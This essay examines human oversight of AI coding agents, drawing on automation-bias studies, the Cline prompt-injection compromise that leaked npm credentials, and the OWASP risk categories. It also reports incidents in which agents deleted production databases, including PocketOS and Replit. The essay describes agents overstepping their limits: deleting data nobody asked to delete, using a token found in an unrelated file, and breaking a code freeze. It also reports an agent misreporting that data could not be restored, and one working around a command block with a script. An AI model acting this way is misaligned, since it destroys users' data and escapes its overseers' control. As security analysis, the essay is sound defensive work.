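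Finally, an approval identifies someone who can answer for the decision. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss argues that approvals no longer do this reliably in code review, because the same record may stand for careful reading, a hurried click or an automatic rule. Voss wants whoever approves a change to be the person named when it fails, and wants automatic merges to remain identifiable as automatic in the history. The first proposal gives reviewers a reason to read the change, but it seems less reasonable for a user who answers hundreds of prompts a day, since she would take the blame for decisions she had no time to consider.

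### How often people really check

In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews*, Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) studied pull requests from five large software projects. "LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", and an LGTM smell is a sign that the review was superficial. Of the pull requests, 64.7% had reviews without comments. When they examined reviews by hand, those without comments were superficial 3.5 times as often as the others. Pull requests without review comments also tended to have more code added after approval, so the reviewer had not approved the final version.

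But they found no significant difference in how often the related issues were reopened. That fits the view that a silent approval contributes little, though many faults never cause anyone to reopen an issue. However, in a study of three open-source projects that Doğan summarises, McIntosh and colleagues found that code with little participation in its review was more likely to have defects after release. Neither study assigned reviews at random, so the difficulty of the changes may have affected both results.

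Developers who review code carefully also seem to be less careful with commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the developers who carefully read all or nearly all of their agents' code often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely.

Tiredness is one explanation, and another is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it enough. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro with 3,132 participants. People answered difficult questions with the help of AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong, and they could always say that they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

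An AI agent can influence even experts' decisions. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports on an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts made four choices between two reasonable methods, and each time the researchers had secretly told the agent to favour one, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. When they had already stated a preference and the agent argued against it, they switched in 60% of cases.

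Both methods were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment measures the agent's influence more than people's failure to check its work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a smaller study, is some evidence that expertise helps people check. In it, 20 professionals did the same data-science task with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's output.

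### Rare commands that do most of the harm

If most approvals are close to automatic, replacing them with a classifier loses little on average and probably prevents some harm. But the worked example assumed that all dangerous commands do equal harm. Suppose instead that 99 of the 100 each take an hour to repair, while the last destroys a company's records and takes 10,000 hours. A classifier that misses 17% of each kind would lose about 1,717 hours on average. A person who approves all 99 small ones but stops the last one nine times out of ten would lose 1,099 hours on average, even though she misses far more commands.

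This helps only if people recognise the worst commands. If she stopped 13.6% of them, the average tester's rate, her expected loss would be about 8,700 hours. The testers' poor performance on clearly dangerous commands is discouraging, though none of the testers risked losing their own company's records.

Anthropic's published tests don't show how reliably the classifier stops catastrophic actions. They don't divide its 52 real cases by severity, and if an agent attempts something catastrophic once in 100,000 commands, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no example. Many users also share one classifier, so a mistake it makes consistently will recur wherever the same situation does.

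Bringing back a prompt for every command would not necessarily help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who has less attention left after each request, and finds that sending her more commands can make the outcome less safe. The result comes from a model, not a study of real reviewers, but it is consistent with the testers' decline after 50 prompts. It supports reserving human approval for the few commands that could do severe damage. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In auto mode, users who want a prompt before every such change have to add a rule that forces one.

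## The Cline compromise and pipelines that read outsiders' text

Auto mode's classifier relies on the user's messages to decide what an agent may do. But many pipelines also feed a model text from strangers, such as bug reports, emails and web pages, and a stranger may write that text to make the model do something its developer did not intend. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because their instructions and the material they work on arrive as a single stream of text. Databases have a similar weakness, but programmers can avoid it with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that language models have no equivalent, so defences can make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out.

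The harm from a successful injection depends on who or what receives the model's output. Suppose a stranger files a bug report about a misspelt menu, and the report leads a model to recommend deleting a folder. If a project maintainer reads the recommendation, the stranger still has to fool her, and she may notice that fixing a spelling mistake doesn't require deleting anything. But if a program carries out the recommendation without review, it deletes the folder, and the stranger has used a permission that nobody gave him.

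### From a public issue to the publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. In December 2025, to save themselves work, its maintainers automated the sorting of *issues*, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) explains that each new issue started a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read the text and could run shell commands.

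The workflow's official permissions were modest. It could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the code, and it ran on a temporary machine. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later runs, with another workflow that published a new build of Cline every night. That second workflow had access to the publishing credentials. Anyone who gained control of the first could leave altered files for the second to load, and so reach the credentials. The parts were connected like this:

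```
public issue
  -> Claude with a shell
  -> shared cache
  -> nightly release workflow
  -> publishing credentials
```

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026. The maintainers did not address it until he made it public on 9 February. They then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials. One of these was a token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. The maintainers deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

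### Eight hours on npm

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent that people run on their own computers. The instruction ran automatically during installation, so developers who installed the update also got OpenClaw without being asked.

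The maintainers released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the token, after an exposure of about eight hours. Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected. Rizwan reports that an audit of every release since December found no other unauthorised version.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, recorded about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected computers is unknown. The blog post *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) treats each download as a separate computer in its headline, but one automated build server can download the same package many times. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that some installations succeeded but not how many.

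Accounts of the severity differ too. StepSecurity called OpenClaw a persistent backdoor because it installs itself as a background service that survives a restart. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not set up or start that service. The added instruction only installed the package, so Plate's account seems more accurate. But the low impact was mostly the attacker's choice, since they could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

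StepSecurity's monitor flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the flag did not block downloads, and the package remained available for more than seven and a half hours after that. If downloads came at a steady rate, about 120 of the 4,000 happened before the flag. A registry that automatically held back flagged releases could have prevented most of the rest, though it would also delay some legitimate releases.

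### How strong the link to the AI workflow is

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* states as fact that the attacker got the token by planting instructions in an issue. The Hacker News also concludes that the attack followed the route Khan had described, but notes that the attacker is unknown. Rizwan more cautiously explains what an attacker could have done through the workflow. He credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in the nightly workflows, but doesn't say who took the token or which issue started the attack.

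The link is still very likely. The route was open for 50 days, it led to the credential that the attacker later used, and the workflows along it showed signs of tampering. The first step, in which a stranger's text deceived Claude, remains an inference.

A third party, not Claude, published the release directly with the token. The maintainers had removed the AI workflow eight days earlier, but the token had already leaked, and removing the workflow didn't revoke it.

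### Improper output handling and excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, has two categories for faults of this kind. One, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers software that passes a model's output to other components without enough checking. Because users can influence that output through what they write, OWASP compares this to giving them "indirect access to additional functionality". In one of its examples, a chat feature turns users' requests into database queries. If a user asks it to delete every table and nothing checks the resulting query, the query deletes them all. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and validating its output before acting on it.

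OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* concerns what the system is able to do. It lists three root causes: functions the task doesn't need, permissions wider than the task needs, and the freedom to take high-impact actions without independent approval. In its example, an assistant that summarises a user's email relies on a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the model into forwarding confidential information to the attacker. Checking the output might not help much, because the forwarded message could be well formed. The developer could have prevented the leak with a plugin that only reads mail, a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must press "send".

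Cline's workflow had both faults. The shell ran the model's commands without human approval, and sorting bug reports did not require a shell. The dangerous access came through the cache, which GitHub makes available to every workflow in a repository, even one that doesn't explicitly use it. Someone who reviewed the workflow's permissions would have found read-only access to the code and might well have been satisfied.

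OWASP revised its list of the ten main LLM risks in August 2026. Prompt injection stayed first, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to other risks being more urgent, and notes that improper output handling now covers more than it did. The ranking is based three-quarters on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify.

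Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on incidents alone. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, says that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare. The count must also depend on how incidents are classified, since one could reasonably file the Cline case under stolen credentials.

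By contrast, practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. OWASP warns that when a model's answer drives a tool call, a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. So a team that worries only about attackers may be preparing for the less common problem. Limits on the actions a model's output can trigger are equally effective whether an attacker deceived the model or it made an ordinary mistake.

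### Restricting what the output can do

OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when that happens. For a pipeline that reads public text, this mainly means limiting the model to a few possible outputs, keeping credentials out of its reach, and requiring separate approval before anything is published.

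Sorting issues needs very few outputs. The model could choose from a fixed list of labels such as "bug", "question" and "duplicate", and an ordinary program could attach the label and reject any other answer. Vercel's classifier has only two labels, but one of them can approve production code. The following table compares three designs, the last of them invented:

| Design | Who can supply text | Permitted outputs | Plausible worst result of deceiving the model |
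|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's issue workflow | Anyone with a GitHub account | Any shell command | Theft of the publishing credentials |
| Vercel's classifier | Anyone who can submit a pull request | HIGH or LOW | A risky change merges without review |
| Label-only issue sorter | Anyone with a GitHub account | One of five labels | A maintainer overlooks a bug report |

The classifier has fewer outputs than the label-only sorter but can do more damage, so a designer has to consider both the number of possible outputs and what the executor does in response to the worst one.

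A model without a shell can't run the code to check whether a reported bug is real, and a model that only picks labels can't answer questions. Written replies are hard to limit to a list of safe options, though a project could save them as drafts for a maintainer to post. Cline removed its AI issue workflows altogether, and Rizwan says any future automation will be read-only and have no shell.

Keeping credentials away from the component that reads public text is harder than it sounds. Cline's issue workflow didn't hold the publishing token, but it could write to a cache that a workflow with access to the token later read. A team therefore has to trace everything the exposed component can write and find out which other components read it. Running the issue workflow on a temporary machine gave no protection here, because the cache outlived the machine. Cline no longer uses the cache in any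 workflow that handles publishing credentials, which presumably makes its releases a little slower to build.

The credentials were also too powerful. The Hacker News reports that the nightly-build credentials gave the same access as the production-release credentials. With separate credentials, a thief who got into the nightly workflow could have published only a test version, which presumably far fewer people install.

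Cline has replaced its long-lived npm publishing tokens with a system in which its GitHub release workflow authenticates to npm each time it publishes. This would have stopped the February release, because there would have been no lasting token to steal. Every version now also carries a signed record of the workflow run and source code it came from, but the record doesn't show whether a maintainer wanted the release. An attacker who took control of the release workflow, as Khan had shown to be possible, might still produce a malicious version with a valid record.

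To prevent that, a person would have to approve each production release in a system the workflow can't alter, before the workflow gets permission to publish. OWASP similarly recommends that the receiving system, not the model, decide whether an action is allowed. The approval would be of little use if the maintainer clicked through it, as people often do with permission prompts. But production releases are much rarer than shell commands, and she could check a list of changes since the previous version. For version 2.3.0, that list would have contained a new version number and one added instruction.

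## The DataTalks.Club deletion and how infrastructure code is applied

Terraform, HashiCorp's infrastructure-as-code program, automatically lists pending changes by comparing a project's text files with the servers, databases and other resources that exist at a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). It matches the two using a *state file*. If the text files describe a database called `courses`, the state file records which database in the AWS account that is. HashiCorp's *State* explains that Terraform uses this record to decide what to change.

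`terraform plan` computes the differences and prints them without changing anything, while `terraform apply` also carries them out. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, `terraform destroy` deletes everything Terraform manages in that project, meaning everything in the state file. The `-auto-approve` option works the same way with `destroy` as with `apply`.

By default, Terraform stores its state file on the engineer's computer. HashiCorp recommends shared remote storage, partly because a local file is easy to lose. If the file is lost, Terraform has no record of what it built, so it plans to build everything again alongside what already exists.

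An ordinary `apply` can also delete resources. HashiCorp warns that if an engineer removes a database's description from the text files and applies the change, Terraform deletes the real database. Other edits make Terraform replace a resource by deleting it and creating a new one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who wanted help setting up passwordless login. The agent kept editing the Terraform files for the site's user pool, where AWS stores user accounts, in ways that recreated the pool or risked recreating it. According to the developer, this destroyed existing users' data, and the agent then prepared another change that would have deleted the pool again.

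### Applying a change by merging it

Under *GitOps*, a program watches the repository that holds the infrastructure files and updates the live system whenever they change, so nobody runs a command. Argo CD does this for applications on Kubernetes, a system for running software across a group of servers. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, it checks for differences every three minutes by default, and other software can deploy a change by pushing it to the repository. If a team also uses GitHub's auto-merge and doesn't require a human review, an agent's pull request can reach the live servers without anyone acting on it.

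By default, Argo CD leaves a running component in place when its description disappears from the repository. If the team turns on "pruning", Argo CD deletes such components, but it still won't delete everything when the repository is empty unless the team separately allows that. Under the default settings, an agent that accidentally deleted all the files would therefore leave the site running.

Automatic syncing makes a bad change harder to correct, because Argo CD can't roll an application back while syncing is on. An engineer has to turn it off or merge another change. An optional "self-healing" setting also reverses direct changes to the live system. This protects against unauthorised changes, but it would also undo an engineer's emergency repair.

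### What happened on 26 February 2026

Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform and runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He recalls in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Claude advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

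He began at about ten in the evening. Claude ran `terraform plan`, which listed about a hundred resources to create where he expected five or six. Claude started applying the plan while he was still thinking about that number. He says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that this happened because he was running Claude in a mode that skips permission prompts. He stopped it and asked why there were so many resources. He had recently changed laptops, and the state file, which he thought was in shared storage, was still on the old one. Terraform had created some duplicates before he stopped it.

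Grigorev told Claude to delete only the duplicates and leave production alone. In the interview he says he also asked to see a list first. Claude started with AWS's command-line tool, which doesn't use Terraform's state file. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive of the Terraform folder, including its state file, from his old laptop and pointed Claude to it so that Claude could compare the new resources with the old. He didn't notice Claude unpack the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one.

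When some of the duplicates would not delete cleanly, Claude proposed `terraform destroy` instead, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more simply. The suggestion was reasonable while the new state file was in place. Grigorev agreed and let the command run. It deleted the course platform's database, its private network, the load balancers that distribute visitors among servers, and the cluster that ran the site. He found out when the website stopped loading.

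The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. AWS had made a backup at two that morning, but the deletion removed the automatic backups along with the database. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support replied within 40 minutes. AWS still had a copy that he couldn't see in his account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He used it to rebuild the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

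Almost everything known about the case comes from Grigorev. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* relies on his post and one news article. His accounts of the decisive moment differ slightly. In the post he writes that he didn't stop the agent, while in the interview he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it". The difference had no practical effect, because Claude didn't need his approval to proceed.

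### One command with three possible results

In an invented example, a project's text files describe one network, one server and one database. An engineer runs the same command in the same folder, and only the state file varies:

| State file in the folder | What it records | Effect of `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | Terraform deletes nothing |
| Written during tonight's mistaken `apply` | Network 7, server 8 and database 9, all unused duplicates | The duplicates disappear and the live site keeps running |
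| Copied from the old laptop | Network 1, server 2 and database 3, which run the live site | The live site disappears and the duplicates remain |

Spacelift, which sells software for managing infrastructure, notes that the command affects only resources in the current state file. With an empty state file it is harmless, so the Terraform Essentials tutorial *destroy* suggests running it three times in a row in case the first attempt fails partway. With the copied file, it deletes the resources the engineer wants to keep and leaves the ones meant for deletion.

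She couldn't see the danger in the command or in the text files, which are identical in all three cases. She would have to look at the list of resources to be deleted, which `terraform plan -destroy` prints without deleting anything. Even that list is easy to misread, because the duplicates came from the same text files as the originals. A list of the duplicates and a list of the originals would both show a network, a server and a database under the same names, and only the identifiers would differ. Grigorev might also have noticed the list's length. He had cancelled the mistaken `apply` partway through, so a list that covered the whole course platform should have looked too long.

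A program that checks commands one at a time would also have trouble detecting the danger, because unpacking an archive doesn't delete any servers and deleting duplicates was the job Grigorev had assigned. It would have to connect the unpacking with the deletion that followed. Claude Code's auto mode, which came out the next month, blocks irreversible destruction unless the user has authorised it. Grigorev had asked for a deletion but had also told Claude not to touch production, so it is hard to say whether its classifier would have blocked the deletion.

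### Grigorev's repairs

Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. He says that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows what that does. I find that believable, and it suggests he lost track of which file was in the folder because he had delegated the work. He also overruled the agent's first piece of advice, which was good, and accepted its last, which was bad. But I think Claude deserves a bit more blame than he gives it, since it had unpacked the archive itself and so had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

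He made several changes afterwards:

| Repair | What had gone wrong | Likely effect that night |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the state file in shared storage | The new laptop had no state file | No duplicates, and so no cleanup |
| Give the new site its own Terraform project | Both sites shared one state file | Deleting the new site's resources leaves the courses online |
| Stop agents running Terraform, and review every plan by hand | Claude applied a plan while he was still reading it | He can reject the hundred resources before any exist |
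| Turn on deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS | One command could delete the database | The database survives |
| Export backups to separate storage every night | The backups disappeared with the database | The site goes down, but he can restore it himself |
| Restore a backup every day and check that it works | He had never fully tested recovery | He has a recent copy ready to start |

Shared storage for the state file would probably have prevented the deletion on its own, because he spent the rest of the evening cleaning up after the missing file. Reviewing plans by hand is the least dependable fix. It would have given him time to check the hundred resources, but he might still have approved the deletion because he believed they were duplicates.

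Agunbiade (2026), in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, recommends a stricter arrangement in which engineers attach each plan to a pull request and an automated pipeline applies it after the merge. Planning uses read-only credentials, and only the pipeline can change anything. Agunbiade works for Gruntwork, which sells such pipelines, but the advice about credentials seems right. Claude's `destroy`, however sensible it looked, would have failed if the laptop had had read-only access.

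Blocking the command would be a weaker safeguard. Grigorev repeats a story he saw online about an agent that wasn't allowed to use `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders, and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. The story is second-hand, but Claude also switched deletion tools on the night of the deletion when the first one had problems.

Grigorev thinks a full approval pipeline would be overkill for one person, who would be approving his own changes. He also kept both sites in the same AWS account to avoid extra work. Self-approval would probably add little, but he could use separate credentials without a second person.

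### How well models write infrastructure code

A model could write perfect Terraform files and still delete the wrong database if the state file were wrong. Badly written code did not cause the DataTalks.Club deletion, so tests of code-writing ability are of little use for assessing the risk of similar accidents. They are relevant, though, to pipelines that apply a model's files without review.

On IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 wrote correct Terraform at the first attempt in only 19.36% of tasks, compared with 86.6% on a set of Python problems. The benchmark itself had faults. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reported that only 59% of the benchmark's reference answers got through `terraform plan`. In *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026), the best model completed 34 of 100 edits to existing infrastructure code. That paper came out in June 2026 but tested models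 from early 2025 and before.

Newer models do much better. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) corrected and updated 186 of the IaC-Eval tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 62.4% of them on the first attempt. The older GPT-4o solved 41.4% unaided and 84.4% when it had access to documentation and up to three retries after seeing error messages. Coding agents normally work with documentation and error messages, so first-attempt scores probably understate how well they perform for developers.

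*FDE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can configure the environment that software runs in. The strongest of seven agents completed 75% of its attempts. All seven failed the same ten tasks, most of which involved packaging software into containers.

In the tests closest to Grigorev's situation, *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents full administrator rights over running systems and did not intervene while the agents worked. The best of 18 combinations of agent and model, Claude Code with Fable 5, did everything required in 28 of 36 attempts. Across all combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a repair worked, 80.9% of those on whether it would last (for example, after a restart), and only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup checks came from just two of the twelve tasks.

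A model that reviewed the agents' logs flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky. Most of these were attempts to find out how the test was scored, but three were destructive, including the deletion of live database files. The review was incomplete, so it may have missed other harmful commands. In 13 of the 18 combinations, an agent also opened a damaged database at least once before saving its log, which can erase the information needed to recover it. An agent can apparently do this kind of damage while only trying to diagnose the problem.

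### Insecure settings

Infrastructure code can also work but be unsafe, for example if it leaves a database open to the internet. Scanners such as Checkov and Trivy look for such settings in the code files. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) used both scanners on code from seven models. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the usable configurations from the three largest models passed Checkov. When the prompt named the exact rules, the best of the three, Claude Opus 4, passed Checkov 23.1% of the time and Trivy 92.5% of the time.

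The Checkov result is less serious than it sounds, because a configuration failed if it broke even one rule. Two of the rules that models broke most often required event notifications for file storage and copies of the files in a second region, and many small websites need neither.

People also write insecure infrastructure code, and *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares it with code written by models. Among files of similar size, code from each model tested triggered 3.2 to 3.9 times as many scanner warnings per resource as 634 templates written by people. But 52 of the 100 prompts asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so many of the warnings came from models following instructions. Without those prompts, the ratio was still between 2.4 and 4.2, depending on the model and on who classified the prompts. The human templates came from public collections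 that include reference examples, and these may well be tidier than the code companies run privately. I expect there is a real gap, but perhaps a smaller one than Shaw reports.

### Policy checks on a plan

A pipeline can also check the plan before applying it. Terraform can export a saved plan as JSON, which a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent can test against the team's rules. A rule might reject any plan that makes file storage public, creates more than twenty resources or deletes a database.

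In Jouini's results, GPT-5.4 failed 70 of the 186 tasks. Terraform's validation caught 28 of the failures, usually because the code used a setting that doesn't exist. In 14 more, `terraform plan` failed, for example because the code referred to a missing resource. The other 28 passed both checks, but Open Policy Agent found that they didn't meet the task's requirements. A pipeline with only the first two checks would have let them through.

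Some of these rejections don't indicate bad infrastructure. GPT-4o had 14 policy failures left after its retries, and 11 of them disappeared once it could read the rules. The rules often required a specific name that the prompt hadn't mentioned. A team that doesn't show the agent its rules will also reject some good changes.

Checking the plan catches accidental deletions much better than scanning the text files does. If an agent removes a database's description, a scanner finds nothing wrong because the settings it would have examined are gone, but the plan lists the database as a resource to delete.

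In the three-resource example, a rule against deleting databases would stop the engineer from destroying the live site. It would also stop her from removing the duplicates, and if she thought she was looking at duplicates, she might well override it. A more precise rule could list the identifiers of the live site's resources and reject only plans that delete one of them. The list would have to be stored outside the Terraform folder, and someone would have to keep it up to date, as with Vercel's list of protected files.

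None of this works if the agent can avoid the check. A policy engine in a pipeline would not have checked the command Claude ran from Grigorev's laptop, so only the pipeline should hold credentials that can delete the live site. According to HashiCorp's documentation, `terraform destroy` doesn't accept a saved plan. To carry out exactly the deletion it checked, the pipeline therefore has to save a destroy plan, test it and pass the file to `terraform apply`.

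## PocketOS and Amazon's Kiro, and the dispute over what caused the damage

A credential that can delete a live database is a risk even in an overlooked file, because a coding agent can read the file. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS lost its production database when a coding agent used such a credential to delete it. PocketOS makes reservation, payment and customer-record software for car rental firms and similar businesses, and it kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

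### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.

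The agent sent a single request to delete the volume that held the production database, and Railway's servers carried it out without requiring confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping clients rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

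Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and a security company's page, *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, dates the recovery to Sunday evening, about two days after the deletion. In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for all its customers.

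The length of the outage is unclear. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry whose text is marked as AI-generated, gives 30 hours. That seems to be a misreading of how long Crane had waited for an answer when he wrote his post. By then PocketOS was already running again on old data, though its recent records were missing for longer.

### Instructions that nothing enforced

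When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this "confession" as proof that Cursor's safeguards failed. It is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible explanation even if it is false. The Cursor rule the agent quoted also forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", which don't include deleting a Railway volume. Crane's stronger argument is that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the companies running the servers have to enforce the limits.

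Fortune reported a similar incident nine months earlier, in July 2025. An agent from Replit, whose AI builds software from plain-language requests, had deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he did.

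Most of this comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Masad said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and build a planning-only mode for the agent. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the model, while the agent kept the permissions it needed to break it.

### The interruption at Amazon Web Services

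The case of Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, is harder to reconstruct because the main account comes from unnamed employees and Amazon disputes it. According to GeekWire's summary of the February 2026 Financial Times report, four people said that engineers had let Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro's plan was to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called this and another AI-related outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

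Amazon publicly responded by blaming "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave wider permissions than intended. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It also said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

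These accounts are compatible on the main point. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* explains that major changes normally need approval from several people, but Kiro had inherited an engineer's overly broad permissions, so the deletion went ahead without that approval. Amazon also told CRN, for *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. So someone presumably either approved the deletion or turned the prompts off, and Amazon doesn't say which.

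Afterwards Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Amazon doesn't explain whether a colleague must approve each change or only who gets access. The rule isn't limited to AI tools, which fits Amazon's diagnosis, but a reviewer could also catch an agent's bad plan.

Another dispute followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone removed the phrase before the meeting it was written for. In another note, a senior vice president reportedly promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that AI had played a part in only one incident,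 in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, having a person between the AI's advice and its execution did not prevent that incident.

### Which details have only one source

| Claim | Who makes it | What others add |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deleted PocketOS's production volume with a token it found | Crane | Abdelwahab confirms it |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Crane | Abdelwahab repeats it, presumably relying on Crane |
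| PocketOS created the token only to manage domains | Crane | Abdelwahab says it had the widest scope Railway offers |
| Railway recovered the data | Abdelwahab | Crane confirms it |
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Unnamed sources | Amazon's statement doesn't mention it |
| The AWS interruption lasted 13 hours | Unnamed sources | Amazon calls it brief and gives no length |
| A misconfigured role caused the interruption | Amazon | Unnamed sources stress that engineers let the agent act without intervention |

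Each party has a stake in who gets blamed. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway sells hosting to people who use agents, and Crane's company had left a powerful token where an agent could read it.

### The same access with a person

Amazon argues that access caused the damage, because anyone with those permissions could have done the same. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* takes a similar view of PocketOS, where the agent "guessed wrong with root access". Abdelwahab puts more weight on judgement, arguing that a person who runs a command knows why she is running it, understands that production differs from staging, and stops to ask for help after a mistake.

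A Railway customer had made much the same mistake 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban describes a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer used the same API command to delete one, but chose the one that held the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The post doesn't mention an AI, though one may have helped.

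So a person with this access can lose a production database in one request, but that customer was repairing the database and had decided to delete a volume. A person doing PocketOS's staging task would have had to search unrelated files for a token, use it for something it wasn't meant for, and delete a volume without checking which one it was. A careful engineer would probably have asked Crane for the right credential before doing any of this.

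The agent's plan may have been less strange than it sounds, however, because wiping a disposable test database and starting again can be a reasonable fix if the mismatch involved a database password. In that case, the agent's worst errors were borrowing the token and failing to check the volume. We can infer even less about Kiro's judgement from its case, because engineers also delete and recreate environments, and nobody has published why doing so was the wrong choice that day.

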